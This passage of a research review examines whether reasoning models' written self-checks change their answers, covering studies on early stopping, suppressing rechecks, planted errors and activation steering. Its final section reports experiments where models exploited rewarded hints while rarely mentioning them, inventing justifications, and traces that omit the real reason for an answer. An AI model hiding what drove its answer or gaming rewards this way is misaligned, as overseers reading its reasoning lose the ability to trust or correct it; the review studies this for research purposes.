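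The extractor's instructions also inflate the confirmatory share, because they require it to record an answer each time it appears, even when the model only restates it or puts it in a box. A trace that ends with "So the answer is 166. Therefore, 166." counts as containing a confirmatory reflection, although the model checked nothing in between. Restatements do not affect the comparison of first and final accuracy, so that comparison is more trustworthy than the confirmatory share.

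The gain also varies widely between benchmarks. The table shows the paper's results in per cent, averaged over the eight models. The last column is the gain divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Gain in points | Wrong answers repaired, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 2.1 | 5 |
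| AMC | 88.4 | 89.0 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2 | 75.1 | 5.9 | 19 |
| MATH500 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 3.8 | 42 |

Every model gained between 3.4 and 8.6 points on Olympiad Bench. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 rose from 95.2% to 98.4% on MATH500, so its number of wrong answers fell by two thirds.

Part of these two gains may be an artefact of answer extraction. AIME answers are always whole numbers, whereas many answers in Olympiad Bench and MATH500 are expressions or have several parts. If a problem has two solutions and the extractor records only the first as the model's first answer, the program marks that answer wrong and the final one right, even though the model corrected nothing.

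Kang and colleagues also report that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, and conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidate answers per output on MATH500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025. Measured in tokens, however, all eight models reflected more on the AIME problems than on MATH500, although the text after the first candidate answer made up a smaller share of their much longer AIME traces. If the repair rates in the table are roughly right, reflection helped more on the easy problems, where a mistake is more often a slip that rechecking can catch.

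### Why training on reflection still helps

Models improve when they train on traces full of reflection, which is puzzling if reflection rarely changes an answer. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, on traces with different amounts of reflection.

The researchers began with correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace at its first candidate answer, closed the thinking block and had the model that wrote the trace finish the output. They repeated this for the second through sixth candidates, which gave six training sets based on the same pool of problems. Traces cut later are longer, so the researchers reduced every set to 28 million tokens. This left 6,754 questions in the set cut at the first candidate and 3,405 in the set cut at the sixth.

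Models trained on the longest traces from Qwen3-8B scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on the shortest, despite seeing half as many questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and reflection after them accounted for 0.3. The 0.3-point gain took 5,636 more reflection tokens per output. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the total gain was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from first answers and 1.15 from reflection.

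Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more reflection show the model several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it solve new problems at the first attempt. They did not test this, which they could have done by comparing traces that repeat one method with traces that try several. Another possibility is that the model learns from these traces to check its work, and starts doing so before it reaches its first answer. The first answers did not get longer, so the model can't have added many checks there, but it may have made better ones.

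The second training experiment tested whether examples of successful correction teach a model to correct itself. For about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one trace in which Qwen3-8B fixed a wrong answer and one in which it only confirmed a right one. From these they built five training sets, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% corrective traces. The share of corrective traces made almost no difference. Accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points, with no trend. The chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, and Qwen's lowest rate came from the set with only corrective traces.

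A likely reason is the mismatch that hampered fine-tuning in the SCoRe experiments, where the mistakes in the examples differed from the model's own.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have that mismatch, but it also mainly improved first answers. Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection rose by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Fewer wrong answers were left to fix after training, so the nearly steady contribution implies that reflection corrected a slightly larger share of them.

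### Stopping at the first answer

If most reflection only confirms an answer, software could end the trace early and save tokens. Kang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B with two small classifiers. One checks each new sentence for a candidate answer. The other uses only the question to predict whether reflection is likely to correct an answer. If it predicts no correction, the software stops the trace at the first candidate answer. Otherwise, it stops at the third.

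| Benchmark | Full trace | Always stop at first candidate | Stop at first or third | Tokens saved by the last method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 79.6 | 21.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 21.7% |
| AMC | 93.0 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 34.1% |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 19.1% |
| MATH500 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 37.6% |
| Average | 84.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 24.5% |

The paper presents using 24.5% fewer tokens as worth the loss of 2.9 points of accuracy, but that depends on the use. The share of wrong answers rises from 15.3% to 18.2%, an increase of about a fifth. The saved tokens are also of little use for voting, which needs at least three attempts, because they cover only a third of one. A more cautious setting of the classifiers saved 12.0% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by one point.

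Stopping at the first detected candidate lowered accuracy most on AIME 2025, by 5.0 points. This is weak evidence that reflection matters most on hard problems, because 5.0 points is one and a half problems out of 30, and the comparison of first and final answers suggests the opposite. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's final answers were only 0.4 points better than its first ones, yet stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The detector is a small model that sees one sentence at a time, so it probably stopped some traces before they reached a real answer. On Olympiad Bench, the gap between first and final answers was 7.6 points, but stopping early lowered accuracy by only 3.3. This fits the suspicion that the extractor recorded some incomplete answers, because a model that has to stop thinking can still complete its answer when it writes the final output.

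A small average gain can therefore matter on hard problems, but these data don't establish that it does, because the AIME sets are too small and neither measure of the first answer is reliable enough.

Other researchers have looked for the stopping point by forcing an answer partway through the trace instead of waiting for the model to state one. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after a forced answer first matched their final one. This makes the possible saving look even larger, but nobody can identify that point until the trace is complete, and the forced answer may change several times between that point and the end.

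In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every line of a model's reasoning trace. If Qwen3 had stopped at the first line where the forced answer was right, its accuracy on the science questions of GPQA would have been 77.9% instead of 55.8%. Only someone with the answer key could stop there, and the figure overstates how often the model abandons a right answer it has worked out. GPQA has four options per question and Qwen3's traces averaged 125 lines, so a model that wavers will name the right option at some point by luck. The researchers reply that the loss from reasoning past a right answer was greater on image questions with open answers than on multiple-choice ones, which luck would not explain.

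One rule that works without the answer key stops the trace once the forced answer has stayed the same for five lines. On image questions, it shortened traces by about half but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that shortening traces and preventing the loss of right answers are separate problems.

### Checks before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' definition of reflection excludes any check made before the first candidate answer. Take a trace that reads: "17 × 12 = 194. Wait, 17 × 10 = 170 and 17 × 2 = 34, so it is 204. 204 − 38 = 166." The model corrects an error, but because its first candidate answer is 166, the study counts the trace as a correct first try with no reflection. If the model had reached 156 before rechecking the multiplication, the same check would have counted as a corrective reflection. Some of what *First Try Matters* attributes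 to the first try may therefore be due to reflection.

*Self-Verification Dilemma*, from February 2026, fills this gap by counting checks throughout the trace. It used traces on AIME, AMC and MATH500 from four open models, three of which Kang and colleagues had also studied. GPT-5 labelled each line as reflective or not. Reflective lines often made up a third or more of the trace, and their share was again highest on MATH500. GPT-5 then divided the reflective lines into "rethinks", which change the approach, and "rechecks", which test an earlier result. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of reflective lines were rechecks.

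About 85% to 95% of the rechecks were confirmatory, so the main finding of *First Try Matters* holds for checks made along the way. But the remaining 5% to 15% is well above 2%. A human expert who labelled 1,000 reflective lines agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them and found that 54 of 482 rechecks, about 11%, were corrective.

The confirmatory share is hard to interpret as waste for two reasons. First, GPT-5's instructions counted a check as unsuccessful if it missed a real error, confirmed a wrong result, or had nothing to find. A model that gets 194 a second time has failed to catch its mistake, which is a reason to improve checking rather than reduce it. Second, even if few checks succeed, their fixes can add up over a long trace. If a trace contains 20 rechecks and one in ten fixes an error, the model has fixed two errors, either of which could have made its answer wrong.

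Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found in *ReasoningFlow* (2026) that checks during the work are also more common than checks of a finished answer. They divided 1,260 traces from three reasoning models and two ordinary models into small steps and had Gemini models label how each step relates to earlier ones. The tasks were AIME problems, GPQA questions and debating topics such as whether to ban flag burning. Traces averaged 19.1 checks during the work and 6.1 of the final answer.

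When a check led a model to explicitly contradict an earlier step, the new step was correct 84% of the time and the old one 64% of the time. The new steps also fed into a correct final answer more often, at 20% compared with 5% for the steps they replaced. This is better evidence that reflection works than any count of changed answers. But it covers only checks that ended in a correction, and the 64% figure means that most of the replaced steps were already correct.

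The model's expressions of approval or doubt also loosely tracked whether its steps were correct. On AIME and GPQA, steps it approved of were correct 78.1% of the time, steps it was unsure about 66.2%, and steps it rejected 45.6%.

*FoE* suggests that checks also become less effective as a trace goes on. Researchers inserted a message into Qwen3-8B's trace that signalled an early error. When the model was still working on its first solution, it fixed the error in 67.1% of cases. In later solutions, it fixed the error in only about 5% of cases. It refused to in 31.1%, and in 64.2% it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the mistake.

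### Suppressing needless checks

If some checks are useful and most are not, it makes sense to skip only those that are unlikely to find anything. *Self-Verification Dilemma* proposes a way to do this using a record of past checks.

The researchers collected about 10,000 rechecks, along with the surrounding calculations, from the model's work on older competition problems and had GPT-5 label each recheck necessary or unnecessary. While the model works on a new problem, a small classifier detects sentences that begin a recheck. For each one, the software retrieves the 30 past rechecks whose calculations look most similar. If more than 80% of them were unnecessary, it inserts a sentence into the trace: "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." The software doesn't interrupt changes of approach, since the classifier detects only rechecks.

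The researchers would have preferred the model to announce its own rechecks, but it often failed to follow instructions inside its thinking block. This is more direct evidence that prompting can't reliably divide a trace into phases than OpenAI's tests with capital letters and keywords. Even the inserted sentence had to be firm, because after a plain "No need to check", the model could go straight back to "Wait, but let me check".

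The table compares this selective method with suppressing every recheck that the classifier detects. It shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with the change in trace length in brackets.

| Model | No suppression | All rechecks suppressed | Selective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0 | 79.6 (−11.4%) | 81.4 (−8.6%) |
| DeepSeek's R1-trained Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 66.7 | 64.2 (−11.0%) | 65.8 (−7.8%) |
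| QwQ-32B | 82.9 | 81.2 (−12.7%) | 83.5 (−8.9%) |

Suppressing all rechecks lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the checks evidently helped even though they confirm a result nine times out of ten. The loss might be larger if they were removed completely, since the model sometimes ignored the inserted sentence.

Selective suppression barely changed accuracy. The small average gains for two of the models are not convincing, because results on single benchmarks moved by up to four points in either direction, and four points on AIME is little more than one problem. The savings are smaller than the paper's abstract implies. Its figure of "up to 20.3%" comes from suppressing every recheck on MATH500. The selective method saved at most 16.8%, also on MATH500, and 8% to 9% on average.

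That saving is much smaller than the 24.5% that Kang and colleagues achieved by stopping early, but it came with little or no loss of accuracy. The two methods ran under different conditions, so the comparison is only approximate. It still suggests that the text after a first answer includes changes of approach that are worth keeping.

A model's own uncertainty can also be used to decide when a check is worthwhile. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that their models' unprompted changes of strategy did not become reliably helpful when the models were uncertain, but inserting an instruction to reconsider helped in those cases. The gains were largest in mathematics and smaller on crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. So the models had some ability to correct themselves but did not use it at the right moments.

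### Other tasks and newer models

Most of these counts come from competition mathematics and from models released in 2025. The closest replication elsewhere is in *FoE*, which compared first and later solutions from five models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA's science questions. Its results are more negative. Among cases in which at least one of the two solutions was wrong, 13% to 19% on AIME 2025 went from right to wrong and only 4% to 7% from wrong to right. On GPQA, 14% to 21% went from right to wrong and 1% to 3% from wrong to right.

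*FoE* mistakenly describes the right-to-wrong figures as the probability that later solutions mislead a model whose first solution was correct. The true probability must be lower, because the cases it leaves out are all ones in which a correct first solution survived. The repair rate is unaffected, since the remaining cases include every wrong first solution. Later solutions fixed 5% to 8% of the wrong ones on AIME 2025 and 1% to 4% on GPQA. Reflection therefore seems to repair even less in science than in mathematics, perhaps because a model that lacks a fact can't recover it by checking.

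The two studies disagree about whether the net effect is good or bad. Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B gained 2.9 points on AIME 2025 after its first answer. For the same model and problems, *FoE* found that right answers turned wrong almost three times as often as wrong answers turned right. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues compare the first answer with the model's final answer, while *FoE* compares it with the model's later solutions. A model may write a wrong alternative and still return to its first answer.

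Models reflect much less after reaching the answer in tasks with long procedures. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave models problems on networks of up to 160 nodes, such as finding the longest of the shortest paths between pairs of nodes. QwQ-32B wrote at least 88% of its tokens before it first reached the correct answer. It checked itself often along the way, and in most cases fewer than 30% of the checks found an error. Zhang and colleagues call this ineffective, but a check that finds an error even one time in five would be worthwhile when a single slip ruins the result.

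In programming, a count of reflections after the first answer may also miss most of the thinking, though the evidence here is a single case. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, from October 2026, gives an example in which Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 thinking tokens for a 12-line program. Only the last 211 came after the complete program had appeared in the trace.

None of these studies has an equivalent of Kang and colleagues' count for models from 2026, and the evidence that exists is thin. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) divided a few traces from open models into direct mathematical work and everything else, including verification and exploration. The second category made up a larger share of the correct traces than of the incorrect ones (53.3% versus 48.3% for DeepSeek V4, 80% versus 67% for GLM, and 80% versus 41% for Kimi). In DeepSeek's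 incorrect example, most of the extra length came from pursuing one line of calculation for too long, not from checking.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) found the opposite association in a smaller model. In 960 Nemotron-4B traces on AIME 2024, incorrect traces contained more unproductive self-reflection than correct ones of similar length, especially repeated calculation. Neither result shows what effect the checking had, since an earlier mistake is also a reason to recalculate. Researchers can't count reflections in the strongest models' traces either, because the developers hide them.

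## Whether the written reflection affects the answer

Counting changed answers can overstate or understate the effect of written reflection. The count misses checks that prevent a wrong answer from ever appearing, and it includes reversals that the model may have made for a reason the trace doesn't mention. A model that has already settled on an answer may also write "Wait, let me check the product" and redo the multiplication with no chance of changing that answer.

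Researchers test what the text contributes by interfering with the reasoning and observing the effect on the answer. They plant an error in the trace, cut the trace short, or strengthen or weaken reflection inside the network. All of these experiments concern mixed reflection.

### Planting an error

For *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata took correct traces from nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They interrupted each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and had the same model continue eight times from each point. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The table shows the interruptions and the median change in trace length across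 the nine models.

| Interruption | Median change in length |
|---|---|
| A correct step written by another model | +6% |
| The trace so far, paraphrased | −37% |
| Random characters mixed into the last step | +18% |
| A paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
| A wrong reasoning step | +16% |
| An invented mathematical fact | +20% |
| The opening of an unrelated chain of thought | +35% |

The models usually recovered, though small models did worse and early interruptions did more harm. In one set of tests that interrupted the trace 30% of the way through, the recovery rate was 65.3% for the smallest model, 94.0% for one with 8 billion parameters and 99.3% for QwQ-32B. When QwQ continued the smallest model's interrupted traces, it recovered in 97.1% of cases, but when the smallest model continued QwQ's, it recovered in only 67.1%. Recovery therefore depends mainly on the model that continues the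 trace, not on the quality of the earlier text.

However, a model that ignored its trace would also have a high recovery rate, because it would give the right answer whatever text was inserted. The text after the interruption suggests that at least some of the recovery comes from models repairing their reasoning. Normally about 15% of sentences in a trace express doubt. That share rose sharply after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. After an invented fact about multiplying by 9, for example, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. But the same model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" after a correct step from another model, so doubt is partly a response to unfamiliar text.

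von Recum and colleagues consider doubt central to recovery, mainly because of what happened when they paraphrased the trace. The paraphrase removed most of the hedging, the model continued in the same assertive style, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other interruption. This doesn't isolate doubt, since a model not trained for reasoning had rewritten everything up to that point. Adding "Wait" after the interruption is a more direct test. On logic problems, it raised the recovery rate by less than one point after a wrong step, but by 7 to 21 points after the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. A nudge to reconsider evidently helps a model get back to the question. It did little for wrong steps, where the models had little room to improve.

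Models not trained for long reasoning can also repair planted errors, but much less reliably. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (June 2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or division in place of multiplication, and the original model finished the solution. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the models. Only the last two are reasoning models.

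| Model | GSM8K, undisturbed | GSM8K, with error | MATH-500, undisturbed | MATH-500, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

When one wrong number lowers a model's accuracy from 88% to 11%, the model's answer clearly depends on what it has written. The larger ordinary models recovered in roughly half of the cases, sometimes explicitly. In a problem about overtime pay, Llama used the planted rate of 1.5, then wrote "However, the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate" and corrected itself. Many planted errors contradict the question in this way, so the model can find them by rereading the question.

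QwQ's accuracy on GSM8K with a planted error was 66.4% when QwQ wrote the opening and only 24.0% when another model wrote it. R1's accuracy was almost the same with either opening. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's habit of checking itself depends on text in its own style.

The effect also depends on the kind of disturbance. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models on grade-school problems and found that a wrong calculation reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60% but harmed large models much less. Changing the units, such as from minutes to seconds, lowered mid-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%, even though the mathematics stayed correct. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that errors in the first step disproportionately affected the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, which fits the greater harm from early interruptions.

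How often models correct planted errors is a poor guide to how often they catch their own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to correct inserted errors, which they learned to do reliably, but they did not get better at correcting errors they made themselves. The study of the self-correction blind spot found a similar gap between planted and natural errors. A model usually makes a mistake because it assigns the mistaken text a high probability, whereas an inserted mistake may be easier for it to detect. These experiments show that a model can use later text to override earlier text, but not how often it does so when nobody has tampered with the trace.

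### Cutting the trace short

Besides using the partial traces and random tokens described in the introduction, Ballon and colleagues replaced the trace with two other kinds of text of the same length. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with answering without a trace. The ranges cover five models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a broader test with up to ten options per question.

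| Text before the forced answer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own trace with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

A trace from another question either left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, even though it has the form of careful reasoning and presumably includes phrases like "wait" and "let me check". So the appearance of deliberation is not what helps these models. The shuffled traces kept a modest part of the gain, perhaps because words from the right topic already make the right option more likely.

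Other experiments suggest that a trace can be useful without making sense. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. These results are compatible with the table because they show only that intermediate text can help a model without carrying meaning.

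In the experiment with partial traces, accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace, where a model might be checking its work or just finishing the calculation. A better design would force the model to answer immediately before and after each reflection.

Another experiment by Ballon and colleagues comes closer to testing whether reasoning can correct an error. They took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to a second, usually stronger model. On GPQA, given the first fifth of such a trace, the second model was right in 21% to 34% of cases if it had to answer at once and in 43% to 68% if it could continue reasoning. Given four fifths of the trace, these ranges fell to 16% to 25% and 26% to 50%, respectively. Further reasoning can therefore correct a bad start, but it becomes less effective as the wrong trace grows. Part of the decline may occur because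 questions that still have a wrong answer after four fifths of a trace are probably harder.

Longer reasoning also made the models more confident in both right and wrong answers, so a confident conclusion after a long check is weak evidence that the check was sound. Forced answers can also mislead. Qwen3-8B's forced-answer accuracy fell sharply over the last tenth of its traces because the model often began to format its answer in a box, which biased the forced answer towards option A.

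Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, combined forced answers with probes. These are small classifiers trained to predict the model's final answer from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A second language model read the same partial trace and reported whether the trace had indicated an answer yet. If the probe can identify the answer long before the second model can, the first model is writing as if undecided when its answer is already largely predictable. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

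Performative reasoning, in which a model keeps writing out reasoning after settling on its answer, was common on easy questions. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, probes of the models' activations could identify the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b early in the trace, well before a reader of the trace could. On GPQA, which is harder, the probes started near chance and improved as the trace went on. For R1, the probe and the reader improved at almost the same rate. The rates differed more for gpt-oss, so some of its reasoning may be performative even on hard questions.

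Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA at similar accuracy. This is good evidence that the rest of the text was mostly unnecessary on easy questions, but weaker evidence of pretence. The reader had instructions to report no answer if the trace did not yet indicate one, so a model that was fairly sure of its answer but checked it before stating it would also look performative.

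The results for reflection itself are more favourable, because backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted substantially. But Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results when they tested whether the shifts happened at the same moments as the reflective passages. A difficult question could cause both the shifts and the reflection without the reflection causing the shifts.

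### Changing reflection inside the network

A more direct test is to change how strongly a model tends to reflect and see whether its accuracy changes. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this without retraining. They collected the model's activations at the token just before each "wait", which was often a full stop. For comparison, they collected activations at the same kinds of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. Subtracting the average of the second set from the average of the first gives a direction v, which points from "about to continue" towards "about to reflect". While the model writes, the software changes its activations h at one layer to

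h + α v ⟨h, v⟩,

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h already points along v. A positive α amplifies the model's existing leaning, and a negative α weakens it. The researchers chose the value of α on a tenth of the data.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two small Qwen models fine-tuned on R1's outputs, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model and test | Unchanged | "Wait" appended | Reflection strengthened | Reflection weakened |
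|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 84.1 (4,755) | 85.5 (10,122) | 87.4 (9,458) | 83.2 (3,716) |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 92.7 (3,585) | 93.1 (7,111) | 93.5 (8,959) | 91.2 (2,439) |
| 1.5 billion, AIME 2024 | 29.2 (6,118) | 30.0 (8,986) | 33.5 (8,132) | 27.3 (5,229) |
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 55.8 (4,558) | 54.5 (9,629) | 58.2 (5,684) | 52.9 (3,319) |

In every row, accuracy rose and fell with the amount of reflection. Question difficulty can't explain the pattern, because the researchers directly changed the models' tendency to reflect. The effects are small, though. On MATH-500, strengthening reflection made the larger model use two and a half times as many tokens and raised its accuracy by 0.8 points. Weakening reflection cut its token use by a third and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, close to the loss from suppressing rechecks with inserted sentences.

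The paper's headline gain of 12 points, from 44.8% to 56.8% on MATH-500, comes from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. A model that seldom reflects unprompted has more to gain than one trained to reflect constantly. The paper also reports gains on GPQA, but several models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of their outputs probably contained no readable answer, so those gains may not come from better reasoning.

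It is also unclear what the direction represents, because it captures anything that differs on average just before a "wait", which could include uncertainty or being in the middle of a solution. Strengthening it also makes outputs longer, and extra length could improve accuracy by itself. Appending "Wait" is a partial control for length. On AIME, the strengthened models used fewer tokens than those with "Wait" appended and were more accurate, so length is probably not the whole explanation. A stronger control would lengthen the traces by the same amount with more exploration and no checking.

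### Steps that the answer does not use

A tendency to reflect can help on average even if many individual reflections do nothing. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to measure the contribution of each step. They make small random changes to the numbers in a step s, which gives an altered step s′, and do the same to all the steps before it, C, which gives C′. The model then has to answer immediately after the step. If P is the probability that it gives its original final answer, the step's score is

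½ ( |P(C, s) − P(C, s′)| + |P(C′, s) − P(C′, s′)| ).

Suppose a model correctly works out an answer of 166 pens and then rechecks that 17 × 12 = 204. Altering only the recheck may not change the answer, because the earlier work still supports 166, so the first term is close to zero. The second term measures whether the correct recheck would pull the model towards 166 if the earlier numbers were wrong. A confirmatory check can therefore get a high score if the model would have relied on it in that case. Counting changed answers cannot detect this reliance.

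Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that altering it changes the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. On competition mathematics from the MATH dataset, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification. In some cases the model wrote a correct check after corrupted steps but still gave the wrong answer that followed from the corruption.

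The score leaves out a step's effect on what the model writes next, because the model has to answer right after the step. For example, "Let me check the product" barely changes an immediate answer, but the recalculation that follows might. The share of decorative steps is therefore an upper estimate of the share the model could skip during its reasoning.

Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished traces largely preserved accuracy, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. This test has the same limitation, since the remaining steps may already include results that the removed ones helped to produce. A training experiment largely avoids this problem. After the researchers fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened traces, the model wrote shorter traces itself. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while the average length fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction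 of a third, although the abstract reports 66%. Such short traces suggest that the problems were fairly easy, so the same cuts may lower accuracy on harder ones.

Zhao and colleagues also found that they could make a model use a check it would otherwise ignore. They computed the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the model's activations while it processed a correct but ignored check. In the best case, this recovered the right answer about 51% of the time. A trace can therefore contain a correct reflection that the model could use but that doesn't affect its answer.

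### What the trace leaves out

A trace can affect the answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]". When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. For hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the system, the rates were 41% and 19%.

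Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking trace may still omit the real reason for the answer.

In a further experiment, Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers matching a hint. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases in most settings. They often invented a justification instead. In one trace, the model reasoned towards the correct option and then abruptly switched to the hinted one. Anyone counting changed answers would have attributed this switch to reflection, although it was caused by a hint the trace never mentioned.

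Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint's influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six types of hint to 12 open reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged its influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. Young also notes that three scoring methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models or studies mean little.

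The hint that was acknowledged least often, at 35.5%, presented an answer as the model's own earlier reply. This influence matters most for reflection because a model reviewing its work always has its earlier answer in its context. A trace may read like a fresh check when the model is mainly sticking to what it supposedly said before.

Such experiments can prove that a trace is incomplete, but not that it is complete, because a model that mentions the hint may leave out something else. The experiments also use questions that the models could often answer without much reasoning. Anthropic points out that on harder tasks a model may have to write down what it relies on. This fits the finding that the trace and the probes moved together more closely on GPQA than on MMLU.

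The final answer usually reveals less than the trace. In a keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of thinking traces but only 28.6% of answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, found that in 55.4% of cases the model mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the answer. In those cases, a separate-context reviewer, which doesn't see the trace, would have no sign that the hint had influenced the answer.
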